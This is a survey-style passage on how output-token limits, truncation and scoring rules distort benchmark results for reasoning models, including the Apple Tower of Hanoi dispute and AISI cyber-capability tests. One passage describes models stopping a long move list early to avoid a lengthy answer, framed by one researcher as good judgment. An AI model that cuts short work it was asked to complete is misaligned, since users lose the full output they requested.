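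Later work seemed to show that partial reasoning can be worse than none. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, measured how many tokens four commercial and open-weight models normally used on mathematics problems, then limited them to between 10% and 70% of that number. At 50%, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with reasoning, compared with 53% when told to answer directly. At 10%, Gemini 3 Flash scored 17% with reasoning and 67% without. Grok 4.1 was much less affected, still scoring 83% with reasoning at 10%. Su and colleagues suggest that an unfinished chain of reasoning misleads the model.

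A simpler explanation is that many of the responses contained no answer. Su and colleagues describe a token limit but no step that forces the model to answer, and their scorer required an exact match with the correct answer. A response cut off before it reached an answer would therefore have scored zero, however good its reasoning was. The scores also seem to come from only 30 competition problems, so 53% and 17% would be 16 and 5 right answers. The results are a good warning against setting a tight limit without forcing an answer. To show that partial reasoning misleads a model, the researchers would have to force the model to answer from its partial reasoning and find that it does worse than with no reasoning.

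Carlon and colleagues made that comparison with Qwen3-14B in August 2026 and found the opposite. Answers forced after 512 tokens of reasoning were about ten points more accurate than answers given without reasoning. They used multiple-choice questions and a different model, so their result doesn't rule out harm in the cases Su and colleagues tested.

In the same study, Qwen3-14B scored 18.2% on MMLU-Pro with a limit of 512 tokens when only finished answers counted. When Carlon and colleagues also forced an answer from each unfinished attempt, it scored 59.7%. But the model could answer about half of the questions without reasoning, which accounts for most of the 59.7%. Evaluators who report scores with forced answers should therefore also report the score with no reasoning.

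Carlon and colleagues usually scored the most probable answer letter, so every response received an answer, even if it was a guess. They checked this method on finished reasoning, where it matched the model's own answer in at least 98.3% of cases. They also repeated their main comparisons by having the model write an answer of up to 16 tokens, and counted missing or malformed answers as wrong. This second method is closer to current practice with Qwen3's reasoning budget, where the software requests a written answer in a second step.

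A forced answer isn't always the one the model would have reached. When Carlon and colleagues let Qwen3-14B continue at length from reasoning that had given a wrong forced answer, it reached the right answer in 27% to 38% of cases. Forcing is therefore a poor substitute for a rerun if the evaluator wants to measure ability. It is defensible if the product will also force an answer, or if the evaluator wants to know how far the model had got. Like an enforced reasoning budget, forcing requires control over the model. If it is done through a second request that includes the unfinished reasoning, as in the split budgets of Nie and colleagues, the evaluator also needs access to that reasoning.

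### Choosing a rule before the run

The right rule depends on the evaluator's question.

| Question | Rule for cut-off responses | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| What will users get within this limit? | Count as wrong, or force an answer if the product does | Truncation rate |
| What can the model do with room to finish? | Rerun with more room, then count the rest as wrong | Upper bound, with the rest counted as right |
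| How good an answer is available after a given amount of reasoning? | Force an answer | Score with no reasoning, and share already finished |

These rules apply to tasks where answering counts as success. If the request is harmful, an empty response may make the model look safer, so counting it as a failure to help needs separate justification.

The evaluator should write down the scoring rule before seeing any scores. Otherwise, in the example with 100 problems, they could pick 80% or 48% depending on how they wanted the model to look, and could defend either choice. The rule should also cover the highest token limit for reruns, faults such as timeouts, and the share of missing responses above which the evaluator won't publish a ranking. That share should depend on the size of the differences the evaluator wants to detect. If two models are five points apart and the limit cut off 10% of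 the responses from each, the missing answers could reverse their order.

For a test of ability, the rule might read: "Continue every cut-off response up to 64,000 tokens. Count any that remain unfinished as wrong, and also report the score the model would get if they were all right. Do not rank two models if the ranges between these two scores overlap."

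## Comparing models whose reasoning differs in length

A comparison between two models can be unfair even when both are scored by the same rule. If one model usually finishes within 500 tokens and the other needs 5,000, a limit of 1,000 cuts off most of the second model's responses and few of the first's. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether to equalize the token limit, the room each model has to finish, or the cost.

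### Three designs

| Design | What is equal | What the result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same output limit | The most tokens a response may use | Which model gives more right answers within that limit | The choice of limit can decide the winner |
| Each model at its own plateau | Room to finish | Which model can solve more of the problems | One model may cost ten times as much |
| Same cost or computation | Money or computing work per question | Which model achieves more with the same resources | The result changes when prices or hardware change |

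Comparing models under the same token limit is fair for a buyer whose product will have that limit, but it is a fair test of ability only if the limit is above the point where each model's score levels off. An evaluator testing ability sets each model's limit separately, so limits of 2,000 tokens for one model and 32,000 for another can be fairer than 8,000 for both.

To compare models at equal cost, the evaluator runs each model at several token limits or effort settings and calculates the average cost per question from the tokens the model actually used.

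### Equal tokens are not equal text, money or time

Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one model's tokenizer produces 20% more tokens than another's from the same text, a 4,000-token limit leaves that model room for one-sixth less text. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* says the testing firm recounts every model's output with one OpenAI tokenizer when it measures speed. Evaluators can't recount hidden reasoning this way. Prices still generally refer to each model's own tokens.

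Prices per token also differ. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists accuracy, prices, tokens and response times on the benchmark's 198 questions as of September 2026. The costs below are estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by the output price and assuming that nearly all the tokens are output.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Output price per million tokens | Estimated cost per question | Time |
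|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.45% | 7,690 | $12.00 | 9.2 cents | 66 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.20% | 4,840 | $20.00 | 9.7 cents | 58 seconds |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.70% | 8,380 | $6.00 | 5.0 cents | 209 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.44% | 8,370 | $3.75 | 3.1 cents | 20 seconds |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 93.69% | 13,760 | $6.00 | 8.3 cents | 267 seconds |

Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used almost the same number of tokens, but Grok cost 60% more and took ten times as long. GPT-5.6 Sol used 37% fewer tokens than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but cost slightly more. The accuracies are within two points of each other, a difference of about three or four questions, so cost and time would matter more to most buyers.

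Two models can generate the same number of tokens but use different amounts of computation. A model with 70 billion parameters does roughly nine times as much arithmetic per token as one with 8 billion, if both use all their parameters for every token.

### Four models at seven limits

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open-weight models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Each model had the same seven token limits, doubling from 64 to 4,096. They collected 56,476 responses and counted cut-off responses as wrong. On GSM8K, the ranking of the models changed with the limit.

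| Model | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.4% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 48.4% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 68.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 79.2% | 91.5% |

Llama-3.3-70B led by 14 points at 256 tokens but trailed GPT-OSS 20B by 17 points at 4,096. Qwen3-32B rose from last place to second. Someone with a hard limit of 256 tokens would get more right answers from Llama-3.3-70B.

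The paper calls all four "reasoning models", but the two Llama models are ordinary instruction models, while Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS 20B were trained to reason before they answer. The reversal is therefore less surprising, since it resembles the crossover within a single model when an evaluator switches reasoning on. Between Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS 20B, the order on GSM8K stayed the same at every limit from 256 tokens upwards.

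Guedes de Souza and Panisson excluded what they call dedicated reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, because an output limit might not restrict their internal reasoning. In the main interfaces described earlier, the limit does restrict that reasoning. The results for Qwen3-32B also show that a limit can strongly affect a model that reasons before answering.

Answer formatting may also have lowered the Llama scores. Guedes de Souza and Panisson's prompt required the final answer in an exact format, and the scorer may have missed correct answers in other formats. Llama-3.3-70B levelled off at 77.6% on grade-school problems, although the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% without reasoning in the test by Nie and colleagues. If formatting did lower the Llama scores, it accounts for part of the 17-point gap at 4,096 tokens.

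On GPQA Diamond, even the highest token limit cut off 59.7% of Qwen3-32B's responses, compared with 0.5% of Llama-3.3-70B's. If Qwen3-32B had been able to finish every response, its score could therefore have been anywhere in a range of about 60 points.

The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, led on GPQA at 512 tokens with 21.2%. Random guessing would get 25% on these four-option questions, so the lead shows mainly that this model reached an answer sooner. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B scored 51.0% and Llama-3.3-70B 50.0%, a difference of two questions.

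### Counting only problems that every model finished

Guedes de Souza and Panisson recalculated the scores on only the problems that all four models had finished, to separate the effect of truncation from that of reasoning. On GSM8K at 4,096 tokens, this left 1,264 of the 1,319 problems, and GPT-OSS 20B still scored higher than Qwen3-32B (95.9% against 93.2%).

Across all MATH-500 problems, GPT-OSS 20B led with 70.8%, against 67.1% for Llama-3.3-70B, though the difference was not statistically significant. On the problems that every model finished, Qwen3-32B led with 86.7%. Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that GPT-OSS 20B had led because it finished more often, not because it reasoned better.

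The recalculation shows that the ranking depended on the token limit, but it is weaker evidence that Qwen3-32B is the best of the four at competition mathematics. The model that finishes least often largely determines which problems remain, and it tends to finish the ones it finds easy, which may favour it. That model doesn't always come out ahead, though. On the 71 GPQA questions that all four finished, GPT-OSS 20B led Qwen3-32B by 21 points. Rerunning MATH-500 with a limit high enough for Qwen3-32B to finish would settle the question better than any selection of problems.

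### Can a higher limit turn right answers into wrong ones?

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also conclude that higher token limits make models overthink, reasoning past a right answer to a wrong one. Even among finished responses, 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, went from right to wrong at some higher limit. In a direct search, they found 1,193 cases in which a model finished its response at both limits but was right only at the lower one.

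Something besides the output limit must have differed between the runs to cause this, because the model normally has no information about the limit. If the computation is reproducible and uses no random sampling, a response that ends after 400 tokens under a limit of 512 will be identical under a limit of 4,096.

The most likely cause is ordinary variation between runs. Guedes de Souza and Panisson used commercial hosting services and set the temperature, which controls random sampling, to zero. They assumed this made the output deterministic, but it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen3 model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts in 1,000 answers to the same prompt.

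They traced the differences to the number of requests that a server processes together, an effect that Verma also observed. The number of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds values, and so the rounding. A small rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the texts diverge. With software that keeps the calculation the same for any number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26.

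Such differences can change whether an answer is right. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K in two 16-bit number formats. Switching the format alone changed whether the final answer was correct on 19% of problems. This matches the highest overthinking rate in the other study, but the model here was smaller, and the 19% includes changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

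The overall score can stay nearly the same while individual answers change. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four models above, with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In one common number format, its accuracy on MATH-500 had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points, although its responses to the same problem typically varied in length by over 100 tokens. The accuracy of reasoning models varied much more on small, hard benchmarks. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 was 9.15 points, enough to reverse many comparisons between models.

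Guedes de Souza and Panisson's own figures fit this explanation. Between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 1.7 points, within the margin of error, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose slightly. If many right answers became wrong, about as many wrong ones must have become right, but the paper reports only the changes from right to wrong.

The choice of hosting service may have added to the variation. Llama-3.1-8B ran on three companies' services and accounts for 712 of the 1,193 cases. Qwen3-32B ran on two and accounts for 78, but it also finished fewer responses, so the comparison is inconclusive.

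The figure of 1,193 also overstates the number of questions affected. The paper describes its counts as unique questions, but it counts a question once for each pair of limits where the model is right at the lower limit and wrong at the higher one. A question that a model answers correctly at 256 tokens and wrongly at the four higher limits therefore counts four times. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, the paper lists 74 cases, but the 19.1% rate corresponds to only 38 questions.

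With several limits, chance alone can produce many apparent cases of overthinking. If a model gets a question right in 90% of runs and finishes its response at five of the limits, there is a 34% chance that at least one right answer is followed by a wrong one at the next limit. In Verma's sweep with Qwen3-8B, by contrast, only one of 1,319 answers went from right to wrong between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens.

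To test for overthinking, an evaluator could repeat the run several times at each token limit, with the same host and settings, and count how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If changes from right to wrong are no more common between limits than between repeated runs at one limit, the results give no evidence of overthinking. Varying the effort setting is a better way to study overthinking because it changes how much the model reasons.

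Luck also inflates the study's estimate of what a buyer could gain by choosing a different model for each question. On GPQA at 4,096 tokens, a buyer who always chose a model that had answered correctly, when there was one, would have scored 27.8 points more than the best single model. Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses, since if four models guess at random on a four-option question, at least one of them is right 68% of the time.

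### A reasoning model that did worse with room to finish

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* offers better evidence that long reasoning can coincide with lower accuracy, because it compares models with different training. It tested 53 models on 14 simple tasks, such as adding or sorting lists of numbers and finding a median. Phi-4-reasoning scored about 7 points lower than Phi-4, a model of the same size, even when the token limit was high enough for it to finish.

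The 1,024-token limit widened that gap but did not create it. Formatting probably does not explain the 7 points, since the two models followed instructions about equally often (97.5% and 96.2%).

The result doesn't hold for all reasoning models, or even for the whole Phi family. The smaller Phi-4-mini scored 54.55% with about 290 tokens, while Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 70.16%, almost 16 points higher, with about 3,170 tokens.

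The study also ran OpenAI's o3 at low, medium and high effort. The model scored 97% at every setting, while its token use rose by about 8%. Its accuracy had little room to improve, so the result shows that high effort was wasteful on these tasks, but it doesn't show that high effort harms accuracy.

The researchers combine accuracy and length in an Overthinking Score, where higher is better:

O = 2AE / (A + E), with E = 1 − (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min)

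A is the accuracy, T is the model's average number of output tokens, and T_min and T_max are the lowest and highest averages in the set of models. The score is low if either accuracy or token efficiency (E) is low. Qwen2.5-14B, with 63.74% accuracy and 260 tokens, gets 0.769, while Qwen3-14B, with 86.52% and about 3,610 tokens, gets 0.727. Few users would prefer the less accurate model without knowing what the extra tokens cost. E also depends on which other models are in the set, so adding one with extremely long answers would raise the score of most of the others. Reporting accuracy and token counts separately avoids both problems.

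### How leaderboards set limits and effort

Three organisations that publish widely used rankings hold different things equal.

| Organisation | Limit | Effort settings | Cost or tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | The developer's maximum for reasoning models; normally 16,384 tokens for others | Separate entries for different settings | Cost, time, and reasoning and answer tokens per task |
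| Epoch AI, on FrontierMath | 1,000,000 tokens for every model | Stated for each run | Token counts in the run logs it publishes |
| ARC Prize | Set for each model | Often several levels | Score plotted against cost per task |

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* comes closest to testing each model at its own plateau. Some models still run out of tokens before reaching a plateau at the developer's maximum token limit, but the evaluator can't set a higher one. On Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% at the "xhigh" effort setting and 96.1% at "max". The difference is less than one question, so it doesn't show that the higher setting made the model worse.

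Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a token limit that is the same for all models working on very hard mathematics problems, for which they can use Python. A run ends at 1,000,000 tokens, and a model that reaches 660,000 must submit an answer in its next message. The prompt includes both figures, so the model can plan around them. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the score at a lower limit by cutting the logs short, as they could if the model didn't know the limit.

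The FrontierMath limit counts both input and output tokens. For a separate set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) sets a limit of one million output tokens per attempt. This allows more output than the FrontierMath limit of the same size, because input doesn't count towards it.

Epoch AI also combines results from 59 benchmarks into one capability index. For each benchmark, it takes a model's highest score across effort settings and hosting providers, because the index is meant to reflect the upper end of what the model can do. This prevents one badly chosen setting from lowering the result, but it gives models with more runs more chances of a lucky high score. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI runs most models 16 times and shows the uncertainty around the average.

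ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lets readers compare models at equal cost. ARC Prize often tests a model at several reasoning levels, and the leaderboard joins that model's results with a line. ARC Prize calculates costs from public retail prices and spends no more than $10,000 on a run. If it leaves out a level, for example because of repeated timeouts, it gives the reason. It counts unfinished tasks as wrong. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences are unreliable.

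A published token limit may not be the one that applied. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested open-weight models through many hosting companies, some of which cut responses off below the requested limit. Properly testing GPT-OSS 120B on GPQA Diamond required more than 32,000 tokens, which several hosts didn't allow. For one host, the service that relayed requests didn't pass on the effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Before comparing two open-weight models on different hosts, an evaluator should check the longest responses and the token use at each effort setting.

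### Two models whose accuracy curves cross

In this example with invented figures, an evaluator tests two models on 500 questions. Model A reasons briefly and is priced at $4 per million output tokens, while Model B reasons at length and is priced at $8. Cut-off responses count as wrong. Total costs are for 1,000 questions and exclude input.

| Output limit | A: accuracy | A: cut off | A: cost | B: accuracy | B: cut off | B: cost |
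|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% | 20% | $2.72 | 11% | 88% | $7.76 |
| 2,000 | 71% | 5% | $3.16 | 35% | 62% | $13.76 |
| 4,000 | 73% | 1% | $3.36 | 60% | 32% | $21.12 |
| 8,000 | 73% | 0% | $3.40 | 76% | 10% | $27.20 |
| 16,000 | 73% | 0% | $3.40 | 82% | 1% | $29.76 |

With the same token limit for both models, A scores 13 points higher than B at 4,000 tokens, but B scores 3 points higher at 8,000. The 3-point lead could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points if the two sets of results are independent. The lead changes somewhere between these limits, so readers of a report that gave results at only one limit would not see that the ranking depends on the limit chosen.

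When each model is run at the token limit where its accuracy levels off, B scores 82% (at 16,000 tokens) and A scores 73% (at 4,000). Counting the cut-off responses first as wrong and then as right gives a range of 82–83% for B and 73–74% for A, so truncation can't explain the 9-point difference. At 4,000 tokens, B's range is 60–92%, which includes all of A's, so a run at that limit alone couldn't show which model is more able.

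Which model scores higher at equal cost depends on the budget. With $20 per 1,000 questions, the evaluator would have to set B's limit slightly below 4,000 tokens, where it scores just under 60%. A reaches 73% for $3.40. A full comparison would use the rest of the budget for A too, for example by having it answer each question five times for $17 and submitting the most common answer. A budget of $30 is enough to run B at its plateau or to run A eight times per question. The evaluator would have to measure whether eight attempts lift A above 82%, because voting doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

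If B's developer halves the price, reaching 76% with B costs $13.60 instead of $27.20, and reaching its plateau costs $14.88. Because neither model has changed, an evaluator who kept the token counts can update the comparison without running the models again.

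## Judging whether a limit explains a reported failure in the Tower of Hanoi dispute

Readers of a published evaluation usually can't rerun the models, but they can often work out whether the output limit could have caused a reported failure. In June 2025, for example, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models collapse on large puzzles, and a widely shared reply attributed the collapse to the token limit.

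### Apple's puzzle study

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025, later at NeurIPS), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks has 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The other puzzles were Checker Jumping (swapping two rows of checkers), River Crossing (ferrying actors and their agents in a small boat) and Blocks World (restacking blocks).

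The researchers asked each model for a complete list of moves and used a simulator to check every move. A single illegal move made the whole solution wrong. They collected 25 responses per model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models.

Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. Reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew but shortened near the collapse, although the models were well below their token limits. The shortening was most pronounced in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have a fundamental limitation in how their reasoning scales.

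### A reply with the wrong formula

Opus and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models had run out of tokens. "C. Opus" was Anthropic's model Claude Opus, and Alex Lawsen worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. Their first version assumed that a model had to write out the full sequence of moves again at every step, at about five tokens per move:

T(N) ≈ 5 × (2^N − 1)²

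"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" concluded that 64,000 tokens were enough for only seven or eight disks, which matched the reported collapse. But its formula gives about 80,600 tokens for seven disks and 325,000 for eight, so neither would fit. The formula also wrongly assumed that the model had to repeat the full list of moves at every step. Apple's prompt asked for one final list, with three numbers per move. DeepSeek-R1 also solved some of the eight-disk puzzles within 64,000 tokens, which would have been impossible if the answer needed 325,000.

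The corrected version counts each move once, at about 10 tokens:

T(N) ≈ 10 × (2^N − 1)

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Tokens if the list also appears once in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2,540 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore prevents any model from listing all the moves for 13 or more disks. It may also do so for 12, because Apple told models in its prompt to include the complete list whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. But the list for eight disks uses only 4% of the limit, so the limit can't by itself explain a collapse at eight disks or fewer. The corrected reply concedes this. Apple's revised paper drops all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

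Lawsen later said the reply was a joke full of errors, according to the news site The Decoder. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen calling it "obvious satire". Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, uses this to dismiss the reply and defend Apple's study. That dismissal goes too far, because a joke can contain valid objections. The reply's token formula was wrong, but its objection that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution was correct.

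### Whether the models ran out of tokens

The minimum length shows only that an answer could have fitted. A model might still have reached the limit while reasoning, so the number of tokens the responses used also matters. The limit can fully explain zero accuracy only if it cut off every response, in which case the average length should be close to 64,000 tokens. In Apple's results, the average fell instead.

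One weakness of this evidence is that Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses that followed the requested format. They report an accuracy of 18.2% for DeepSeek-R1 on eight disks, which isn't possible with exactly 25 responses but would fit 4 correct responses out of 22. If the filter removed cut-off responses, the average length of the rest would be misleadingly low.

Token limits are unlikely to explain the failures on smaller puzzles. In a replication, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without reasoning, and two DeepSeek models on puzzles with up to eight disks. Accuracy still collapsed even though the 30,000-token limit cut off no responses, so a higher limit would not have helped. They ran each test only once, so the exact size at which each model failed is uncertain.

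The position of the first wrong move is also evidence against truncation as the cause. In Apple's study, models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 needed for ten. A token limit cuts off the end of a response, but the moves before the cutoff should still be legal.

Another way to test the explanation is to keep each response short. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. They ran each size from three to ten disks ten times, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks. The two copies mostly made legal moves but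 went back and forth without reaching the goal.

### Errors that build up over a long answer

A long solution can cause failures even when it fits within the limit. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would then solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. Its accuracy would seem to collapse even though it was equally reliable on every move. Splitting the solution into short requests wouldn't prevent this, because one wrong move still spoils the whole attempt. The result from Dellibarda Varela and colleagues is therefore evidence against the output limit as the explanation, but not against accumulated errors.

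Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. The model then failed completely at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with sampling. So sampling wasn't the main cause, but a model can also make mistakes without it, and those mistakes accumulate. Shojaee and colleagues also point out that models failed on much shorter solutions, such as 24 moves in Checker Jumping and 11 in River Crossing. Accumulated errors are a plausible explanation at those lengths only if models are much more likely to get each move wrong than in the Tower of Hanoi.

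Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, varied the length of the answer without changing the size of the puzzle. They always used ten disks and asked for only the first c moves, for different values of c. Their prompt gave the model a rule for finding each move, and they numbered the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed as c grew.

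The simple formula with independent errors did not fit their data well. They got a better fit by assuming that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens, add up until they cross a threshold. The predicted accuracy is:

a(c) = P(X < q / (r × c²))

Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of ways the model can plausibly go wrong, and X is a random number from a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. As c grows, the threshold on the right shrinks and accuracy falls. The experiment shows that accuracy can collapse as the answer gets longer while the puzzle stays the same. But a good fit with two adjustable numbers doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition.

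If errors on single moves are the problem, checking each move should help. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini the solution strategy and the current position, and asked for one move per request. With up to 12 disks, its error rate was at most 8% on any step. Asking several times for each move and taking the most common answer can remove errors this rare. Pushkin and Abbé report that other researchers used a similar method to solve a million-step Tower of Hanoi task. The model had software to keep track of the position, so this result doesn't show that it could write the whole list of moves alone.

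The same method worked less well on Checker Jumping. With 12 or more checkers on each side, o4-mini got certain steps wrong more than half the time, and repeated voting settled on the same wrong answer. The model often left out one checker from a long row of identical ones when it wrote the new position. The way a puzzle's pieces are represented can therefore cause failures that have little to do with planning or token limits.

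Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether accumulated errors count as a failure of reasoning, but a higher output limit would not fix them. Apple's side can point out that supplying an algorithm didn't help in either the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, although following instructions should be easier than finding a solution. But the algorithm supplied for Checker Jumping was a trial-and-error search, which can take many more steps than the solution itself.

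### Models that abbreviate, and models that write a program

Some models may have declined to write a very long list. Opus and Lawsen quote a response from another user's replication in which the model writes that the pattern continues and that it will stop there to avoid making the answer too long. The Decoder quotes Lawrence Chan of the evaluation organisation METR, who argues that shorter reasoning on large puzzles shows good judgment, because the model recognises its limitations and looks for an alternative to thousands of error-prone steps.

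This could explain why reasoning became shorter and why some lists were incomplete, but not an illegal move early in a list. A model that expects a long answer might conceivably take less care from the start, but then asking for only a few moves at a time should have helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it did.

Opus and Lawsen also asked several models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Listing every move would have taken about 328,000 tokens, but the models wrote the program in under 5,000. Opus and Lawsen describe the accuracy as very high, but they give no exact figure and acknowledge that they ran too few trials for a reliable estimate.

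The programs show that a model can state the method for a puzzle whose full solution it has no room to write, but not that it can carry out the method itself. Apple's researchers object that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test step-by-step execution. That objection matters little to users who can run the program, as they can in many AI products, but it does matter when the question is whether a model can follow a long procedure unaided.

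### Puzzles with no solution

In River Crossing, an actor may not be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues state that any number of actor-agent pairs can cross in a boat for four or more people, but at most 2k − 1 pairs can cross in a smaller boat for k people. A boat for three can therefore serve no more than five pairs. Apple's original tests included larger groups with a boat for three and marked the models wrong for not solving them, although no token limit or improvement in reasoning could have changed those scores.

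Apple's revised paper includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say their main finding stands because most models already failed at three pairs, which is solvable. This is a fair defence of the results for the models they tested, but not of a general claim about reasoning models. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, it had little trouble with a boat for two, and with a boat for four it reliably solved puzzles of up to 100 pairs, with up to 200 moves. It had most difficulty with five pairs and a boat for three, which has a shorter answer but few valid solutions, so a long answer alone doesn't make a model fail.

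### Checks for other reported failures

The same checks work for any task that requires a long answer, such as translating a document or writing a large program.

1. **Minimum answer length.** Confirm that the task has a solution, then write out the shortest correct answer in the required format and count its tokens with the model's own tokenizer. Add anything that the prompt requires in the reasoning. If the total exceeds the limit, the item can't measure ability and should be left out.
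2. **Actual token use.** Plot the length of each response against the size of the task. The average alone can hide a mixture of cut-off responses and failures far below the limit.
3. **Stop reasons.** Count them for all responses, including any that a format filter removed.
4. **A shorter answer format.** Ask for part of the same solution, such as the first 50 moves. If accuracy recovers, length was part of the problem, and the token counts can show whether the cause was the limit or accumulated errors. Asking for a program is also useful, but its score belongs in a separate column because it measures a different skill.

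## Estimating what a model could do with a larger budget

An agent can run out of its total allowance of tokens, steps or time even if none of its responses was cut off. The scoring program then marks the task as failed, just as it would if the agent had tried everything and given up. An evaluation can therefore pass every check for cut-off responses and still understate what the model can do.

Estimating what a model could do with a larger budget matters most when a test has to rule out a dangerous capability. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published tests of how well agents attack computer systems. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could change a risk assessment.

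One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In July 2026, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, it would probably have failed every attempt.

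The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, so even ten failures at the full budget would not rule out the ability.

### Longer reasoning, more steps and more attempts

An evaluator can give a model more test-time compute (the computation it uses while answering) by letting it reason for longer before each reply, take more steps, or attempt the task from scratch several times. Performance on a task may improve with one of these but not the others.

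More steps help most when the agent can check its work, for example by running a program, reading the error message and fixing the mistake. A model that reasons longer before a single reply gets no such feedback.

Repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

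If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, ten attempts give it a 40% chance of at least one success. That is useful only to someone who can recognise the successful attempt, such as an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked. A patient who receives ten different diagnoses can't tell which is right.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, they fixed the reasoning budget at 16,000 tokens per model call, so a larger total budget allowed more steps and resubmitted answers but not longer reasoning before each step. They also calculated what would happen if ten separate attempts shared the same total budget.

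On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, one long attempt solved 41.7% of the questions on average and ten shorter ones solved 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the figures were 62.5% and 65.3%, although three of the newest models did better with one long attempt. With ten attempts, a question counts as solved if any attempt is right, so those scores overstate what a user without an answer key would get.

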